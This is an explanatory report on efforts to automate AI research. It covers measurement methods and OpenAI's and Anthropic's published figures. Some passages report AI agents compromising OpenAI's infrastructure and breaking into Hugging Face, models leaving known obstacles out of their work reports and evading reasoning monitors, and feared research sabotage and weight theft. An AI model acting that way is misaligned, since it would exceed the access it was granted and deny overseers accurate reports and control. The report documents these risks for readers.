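# Programmes to Automate AI Research: What Companies and Governments Have Disclosed

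## What it means to automate AI research, and how it is measured

AI R&D automation means handing AI research and engineering work over from people to AI systems. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, employ people to write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. They increasingly give parts of that work to models they have already built, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Technical primer*.

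The idea that automating AI research could be self-reinforcing goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) and other accounts still use.

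Automating AI research is narrower than automating science. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on its July 2025 workshop, limits AI R&D to scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes research on making AI safe and secure. Under either definition, an AI system that predicts protein structures or runs a chemistry laboratory overnight doesn't count. Its discoveries may be worth more than a better training method, but they don't make the next AI system better at research. Most government programmes fund this kind of AI for science.

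### The work behind a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of examples. In post-training, its developers train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered sorting a lab's work by these stages but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code are part of every stage.

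Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work by activity instead. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be much use here, with tasks such as "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* gives as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

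Deciding means choosing which questions should get people and chips. Epoch gives the example of deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, a task that calls for research taste. Research taste is judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an idea. Designing means turning the question into a test by settling what will differ between two training runs, what will stay the same, and what result would count as success. Building means writing and debugging code, gathering or generating data, and putting together benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to score models.

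Running is active work, which Epoch divides into watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the finished model available to its users. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describes how the team behind OPT-175B, a large language model, spent much of the day looking at curves on a screen. They paused unstable runs, restarted from saved copies, lowered the learning rate when the model's error behaved oddly, and swapped out failing machines.

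In the analysis phase, people compare the runs and work out whether an apparent gain is real. Then they report their findings, typically in a memo to the colleagues who will decide what to do next. Epoch suspects that AI systems may not need the memo if they have other ways of passing findings to one another.

### Code, experiments, directions and successors

People use "AI building AI" to mean four different things. Suppose a lab wants to know whether more worked proofs in the training data would make a model better at mathematics. AI can write the code for the test. It can also run the experiment by starting twenty small training runs, restarting the ones that crash and tabulating the scores. The third task, choosing the research direction, comes before both and means deciding that proofs, rather than longer training or a different network design, are worth the computing time. The fourth,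 recursive self-improvement (RSI), means that AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work, and the successors then do the same.

The public evidence is strong for code and weaker for other parts of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, reports that AI generates most new code at several frontier labs, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) relays an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. The AI systems there run experiments under human direction.

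There is less evidence about AI systems choosing research directions. According to AISI, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outdid human experts. This is one part of research taste, but it is far from setting a research agenda, because someone else had already written down both ideas.

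Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same progression among the company's human staff. Newcomers fix reported problems, such as a broken export button. More experienced people get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next.

Much of the disagreement about whether RSI has begun is about what the term means. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out that some companies use it for any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only for full autonomy. In the loose sense, RSI is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) summarises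 an interview in which Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that companies are using AI in more and more steps of their own R&D rather than asking a model to improve itself. The term is useful only in the strict sense, which AISI's primer also uses.

### Epoch's automation levels

Epoch's post provides a scale for the many degrees of automation between an AI that wrote some of the code and RSI. It rates every task from 0 to 5 based on an estimate of how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since used this scale to build an index of its own research, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

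| Level | Division of work | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | Two research leads agree, without any AI, which project gets the next block of chips |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, but the work goes on as before | A researcher asks a chatbot to polish a memo |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer writes a data-cleaning script with AI suggestions and checks each line |
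| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI writes most of a new benchmark's software, and an engineer decides how it fits together |
| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | Asked why a training run went wrong, AI reads the logs, tests explanations and proposes a fix for approval |
| AL5 | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI notices a fault in a run, finds the cause, tests a repair and deploys it |

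Levels apply to individual tasks, not to companies. A lab could have AI at AL5 on dozens of routine tasks but at AL1 on choosing its research agenda, and it would still be far from RSI.

The Epoch AI post describes its ratings as quite subjective. Its task list was drawn from existing literature and brainstorming, and a notice states that the post gives its authors' views, not necessarily those of Epoch AI. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before research sped up dramatically. A footnote also raises the possibility that future AI will make progress by routes that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture that progress.

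### Why uplift is not acceleration

Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster models improve than they did in an earlier period. A lab can have a lot of uplift but little acceleration.

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The 80 days shrink to 8, the 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days:

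1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

If AI makes 80% of a project's work ten times faster, the people doing that part see a tenfold gain, but the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Making that part a hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup to about 4.8 times, and even if it took no time at all, the project could go at most 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Reducing the share of work that AI doesn't speed up helps more. If AI makes 95% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 6.9 times faster, and the maximum speedup rises to 20 times.

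Which tasks automation would leave to people is partly guesswork. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives a more mundane example of a task that might remain, negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. It also notes that designing algorithms had looked like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

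The calculation also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which it probably won't. If writing code takes almost no effort, a lab may run many rough experiments instead of thinking hard about a few, and the gain could then exceed the calculated 3.6. Or it may write a lot of code that it wouldn't have bothered to write before.

Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not supply. A training run that fills a cluster for two weeks will do so however quickly an agent wrote the script, and ten times as many ideas would leave more experiments waiting. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as AI being as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. Research itself need not go five times faster, because only the labour has increased. Better software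 can get more out of the same chips, so the limit isn't absolute. Chan and colleagues think that shortages of computing power could reduce the speed-up but still find some speed-up plausible.

Estimates of how much faster labour must get to double the pace of AI progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post about one of Anthropic's models from the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes this to mean labour running about 40 times faster. It estimates that about 5 times would be enough, though its author calls that figure a guess. Given this range, a lab that truthfully reports fivefold uplift might be improving its models twice as fast as before, or hardly any faster.

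AI progress can speed up without automation when human researchers adopt new methods. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general model ability, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

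Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Progress must be running at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to reach that rate. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

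### What the usual figures measure

The share of code that AI writes is easy to publish but is probably the weakest evidence of automation. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers might be less than twice as productive even where AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The share is also little evidence of automation in any phase except building. It is not among the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

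Staff surveys can cover work that leaves no trace in a code repository, and they let a company compare its safety team's answers with its pretraining team's. But respondents have to imagine how the same month would have gone without AI. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic cautioned that its survey results and code counts likely overstate the true gain. A better method would be a controlled experiment that compares how people alone, AI alone and people with AI perform on comparable tasks. However, skilled participants are expensive, and human performance is hard to reproduce from one trial to the next.

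Task success rates come from tests with known answers or scores. METR, which evaluates AI models, hired programmers and timed them to measure how long each task takes a person. One task, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool for testing trades, takes people about eight hours. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them around three hours.

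The main weakness of these tests is that their tasks are tidier than real research, which has vague aims and involves several projects at once. According to Chan and colleagues, such scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Test problems may also have leaked into the models' training data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees.

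Benchmark trends track scores from one model to the next, so they provide evidence about acceleration, whereas surveys and code counts provide evidence about uplift. Their main weakness, which the reasoning models exposed, is that a steeper trend doesn't reveal its cause. The trend also flattens once models score close to the maximum, regardless of underlying progress. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much less computing power is needed each year to reach a fixed score. If half as much is needed, efficiency has doubled. This measure is closer to what researchers produce, but it can't separate a person's idea from an AI's either.

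Compute allocation is the division of a lab's computing power among activities such as training, experiments and serving customers. If AI is taking over research, a larger share should go to running finished models inside the company. But this share measures effort rather than results, since thousands of agents can use a lot of computing power on poor experiments. The lab also has to classify every job on its cluster, and Chan and colleagues list the systems for doing so as still to be developed. Anthropic published its own breakdown in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

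Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. They would worry more if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also found more defects in AI-made work than if only one of these happened. Together, the changes would suggest that human oversight is falling behind what the research needs. They would share some of the figures only with auditors or governments, and they expect companies to volunteer strong benchmark results and sometimes leave out weak ones. For now, companies mostly decide what to disclose. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does, the computing power that goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement began as an AI's idea.

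## OpenAI: from a research intern in 2026 to an automated researcher by 2028

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced target dates for automating the company's own research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* gives the targets as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman hedged the first date, calling it "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

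News reports of the livestream describe the two systems loosely. The Decoder reported that the intern would significantly speed up human scientists' work and the 2028 system would be fully autonomous and run its own projects. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took the 2028 target to mean original research from start to finish.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its first target, the research intern. The announcement defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it. Some of these tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published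 the assessment.

The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished only one multi-day task in five would arguably meet it.

OpenAI now describes its 2028 goal as an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). The Decoder's account of the livestream did not mention supervision. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a system could run whole projects by itself and still answer to a person, but the newer one is easier to satisfy. OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards it.

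### What OpenAI measured in September

According to the September post, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent. This ratio is the post's most widely repeated figure. Before June, total agent time had been lower than total human time.

The figure measures agent time, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates as 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human time. Fortune (2026) misread it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. If an engineer leaves four agents running all day, they add four agent-workdays to the total even if three of them spend the day looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

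Spending has the same weakness as a measure. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference (running finished models) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Both figures are at API prices, which OpenAI charges outside developers, so they measure the volume of use rather than the cost to the company. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

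OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's six categories of research work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so counting output probably understates how much agents help with planning. Still, the result fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

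Some of the better evidence is that researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. This saves researchers time, but the saving is modest compared with the cost of a large training run.

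In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that time. More computing power would allow more experiments even if agents contributed nothing.

OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the results from records of the work, excluding cases where the outcome was unclear. The success rate generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the post, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics, as Amdahl's law would predict.

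### The November update

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18, 2026, focusing on what agents finish without help. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These are large gains in seven months. The definition of the intern includes tasks lasting a few days, but the longest tasks in OpenAI's headline results fit into one working day, and agents failed to complete about two-thirds of those unaided. This doesn't contradict the September announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, but the intern that OpenAI says it has built needs a fair amount of supervision.

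"Jagged" means that success varies a lot with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with two that iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) took from the report.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
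| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Success rates vary less across broader categories of task. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

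This variation makes the headline trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Imagine that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and that agents never get any better at either. If monitoring makes up 20% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate is

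0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%

If researchers learn what agents are good at and monitoring grows to 60% of the tasks, the rate becomes

0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25% ≈ 57%

The success rate would have risen by 21 percentage points with no improvement in the models. But the September post describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. If those tasks were also harder for their length, the published trend would understate the improvement, because grouping tasks by length does not account for other differences in difficulty. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would separate model improvement from changes in the tasks, though the set would gradually stop reflecting what researchers need.

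*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, used OpenAI's data to estimate the longest tasks at which agents still succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark tasks gives nearly nine hours, 33 times as long.

Part of that gap comes from how the two sources time people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimate about three times too high. The 80% success threshold also matters. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so a threshold near 50% would give a length of hours from the same data. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful for work that a researcher can check quickly, but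 it isn't for an overnight run on thousands of chips.

Use of the agents kept growing through the autumn. Median daily use rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. According to iXBT, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once by mid-October, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. The report puts agent time at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Infobae specifies calendar days, whereas September's figure of 3.1 was per workday of human labour, so the two aren't directly comparable. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day.

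OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The first answer implies a rough estimate of uplift. If a team of ten would accept shrinking to six, then six people with agents must seem at least as productive as ten without:

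10 / 6 ≈ 1.7

That is much less than the growth in agent time might suggest. It is also only an opinion about a hypothetical trade, and it assumes a team's output is proportional to its size.

The evidence above is about uplift, while the report's evidence about acceleration comes from the models' capabilities. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, a small difference given that the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. OpenAI has since published its record of pretraining loss, which shows a sharper change.

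### Who had the ideas

The November report also includes researchers' accounts of where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, according to Infobae. Models helped implement those ideas.

The answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on November 17. Pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed every idea they named for either model to people.

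These are recollections from a few people, and credit for an idea that emerges in conversation is hard to divide even between two humans. They also cover only the ideas that made it into the models, so an agent that had ruled out ten bad ideas before anyone used computing power on them might not be mentioned.

Researchers still think they have better research taste than the agents. They complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. One pretraining researcher said they were better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

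### The July incident and the computing power that moved

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. One of its models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI calls these events the Hugging Face incident.

On July 20 the company shut down its container service, which provides the isolated computing environments used in training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Some workloads resumed under stronger controls and others stayed paused. Most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safety and security measures.

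On August 7, OpenAI added a second restriction, requiring work on Astra to move to higher-security environments. It had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives the July incident and the Astra finding as the two reasons for strengthening the company's controls.

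The September post shows what happened to the computing power in the week after August 7. The allocation of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI doesn't give the starting sizes of the two groups, but these percentages are enough to work them out. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and B is everything else, then

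0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

So out of every 100 GPUs, roughly 25.5 were on Astra-class models and 74.5 on others. The restriction took 15.1 away from Astra-class models, while other models gained 12.8. The total fell by about 2%, to 97.7, which OpenAI calls "largely unchanged".

A restriction that more than halved the work on one class of models barely reduced the use of chips. OpenAI also concludes that researchers will find another use for computing power when new controls block one use. This matters for any proposal to slow AI development by restricting particular models, because the freed chips could go to developing the next model.

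The restriction may still have affected progress, despite these figures. Researchers presumably had a reason for prioritizing Astra-class experiments, and they may have learned less from the replacements. The data also cover only one week of reinforcement-learning workloads at one company. A longer restriction might have left researchers short of worthwhile substitutes, or given them time to find better ones.

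Documented staff time on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, also grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. The growth came from new hires and from existing researchers changing projects, and it picked up significantly after the incident.

### Self-improvement under OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely. In its September post, it warns that alignment and safety research may not keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In an essay published at the same time, Pachocki said that OpenAI strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to RSI, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

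OpenAI's position on whether it wants RSI is less clear. The September post calls progress towards aligned RSI important for the company's mission, but also says that rapid RSI isn't necessarily an outcome to pursue. The November report adds that readers should not take it as a sign that OpenAI intends to pursue full RSI. The main argument for going ahead is that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. OpenAI promises to slow or stop if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but does not define that level of risk.

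OpenAI's formal rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which tracks AI self-improvement alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI R&D. One sign would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

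In an informal survey in the November report, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The survey seems designed around the High threshold.

The formal assessment relies more on tests, which OpenAI has had to keep replacing. In December 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report published with the model) listed four tests for this category. One of them, OPQA, turned out to include problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI introduced a newer set with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the five tests in that set.

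The evaluation closest to daily research tests a model on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI judged this score to be below its indicative threshold for High.

Another test, NanoGPT, gives an agent a single GPU and a small language model, and asks it to reach a set level of accuracy in as little training time as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves:

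score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model in about 28% of the original time. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the system card cautions that success at this scale doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a frontier training run.

The other three tests cover writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, improving an existing model through post-training in five hours, and machine-learning competitions. The post-training test uses a similar score. If the starting model gets 20% on a benchmark and a professionally tuned version gets 60%, an agent whose version reaches 50% scores 0.75 for closing three-quarters of the gap. An AI judge gives zero to any attempt that cheats, for example by training on the test questions.

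According to OpenAI, no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it, but the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol didn't. OpenAI calls Astra the first model meeting this threshold that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier.

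In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes the dangers that OpenAI associates with this rating. One is that a model could corrupt research by altering test results, generating unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work might look ordinary and cause no harm at first, but the damage could carry over into later models. Another is that research agents could obtain passwords or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run without authorisation.

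Two other findings in the GPT-6.2 system card make the first danger more worrying. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment of internal training and testing. The same commentator sees some value in these steps but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

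### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides of the dispute that broke out that month over how OpenAI's safety staff may communicate with outsiders.

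OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being faulted for how the communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was conducted, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

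The two accounts could both be true, because a researcher could break a rule on sensitive information during a conversation that the job required. Whether dismissal was fair would then depend on what the researcher shared and what the rules allowed, and neither side's public statements settle that. The answer matters beyond the three researchers' careers because nearly every figure OpenAI has published about automating its research comes from its own measurements. An evaluator such as METR can check those figures only if people inside the company are free to explain the data.

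## Anthropic: how much of its research Claude now does

Anthropic has not announced targets like OpenAI's for 2026 and 2028. It publishes measurements of how much of its research its Claude models do, and it warns that the trend could lead to RSI. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company's Anthropic Institute, includes a timeline of how Anthropic builds its models. The last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, is dated "20XX?". Anthropic writes that RSI hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

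Anthropic has no target date for RSI, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, counts it among several companies focusing on the idea, and the essay describes Anthropic as already handing AI development over to Claude.

The essay includes an extrapolation but no firm timetable. If the trend in task length continues, in 2026 AI could manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. In January 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI might handle most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months (Fortune, 2026). His forecast was for the whole industry and covered engineering but not the choice of what to research.

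### Code, and what staff make of it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. This difference in definitions had already caused an argument in October 2025, when Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed Amodei's statement that AI was writing 90% of the company's code and put the share of merged lines at about 50%.

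Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If the filing and the essay count code the same way, daily code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, though the engineers' useful work is unlikely to have grown as much.

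The code that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude is also puzzling. In the spring, it was up to 20% of a total that had grown eightfold. On the filing's figures, it was up to 10% of a total that had grown 45-fold. As a multiple of everything an engineer merged in 2024, that comes to

0.2 × 8 = 1.6 in the spring, and 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 in the autumn

Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are surely not typing four times as much code as they did in 2024. A footnote in the June essay suggests an explanation for the apparent increase. Anthropic's system for crediting code to Claude misses some of it, and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share may therefore be higher than the published one, and some of the growth in total code may come from those automatically generated files.

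Anthropic made the filing ahead of a share listing that could be the largest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The company has an interest in showing investors that its product transforms engineering, but it also faces legal risk if the filing misleads them. The counts are therefore probably accurate, though it is less clear how well they measure productivity.

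Staff estimates of uplift are lower than the code counts. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet announced. For the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In later informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

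The answer changes a lot if the question covers only existing projects. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labour.

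Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code clearly succeeds at a user's task without needing correction. A Claude model judges each session. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other guidance. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

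Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### Three tests of research skill

*When AI builds itself* also describes three tests of Claude's ability to do research. In the simplest, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

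If the original program takes an hour, Opus 4 cuts it to 20 minutes, the person to 15 minutes and Mythos Preview to just over one minute. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't predict how much faster a real training run would go. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all start from the same code. It is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising a program when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method.

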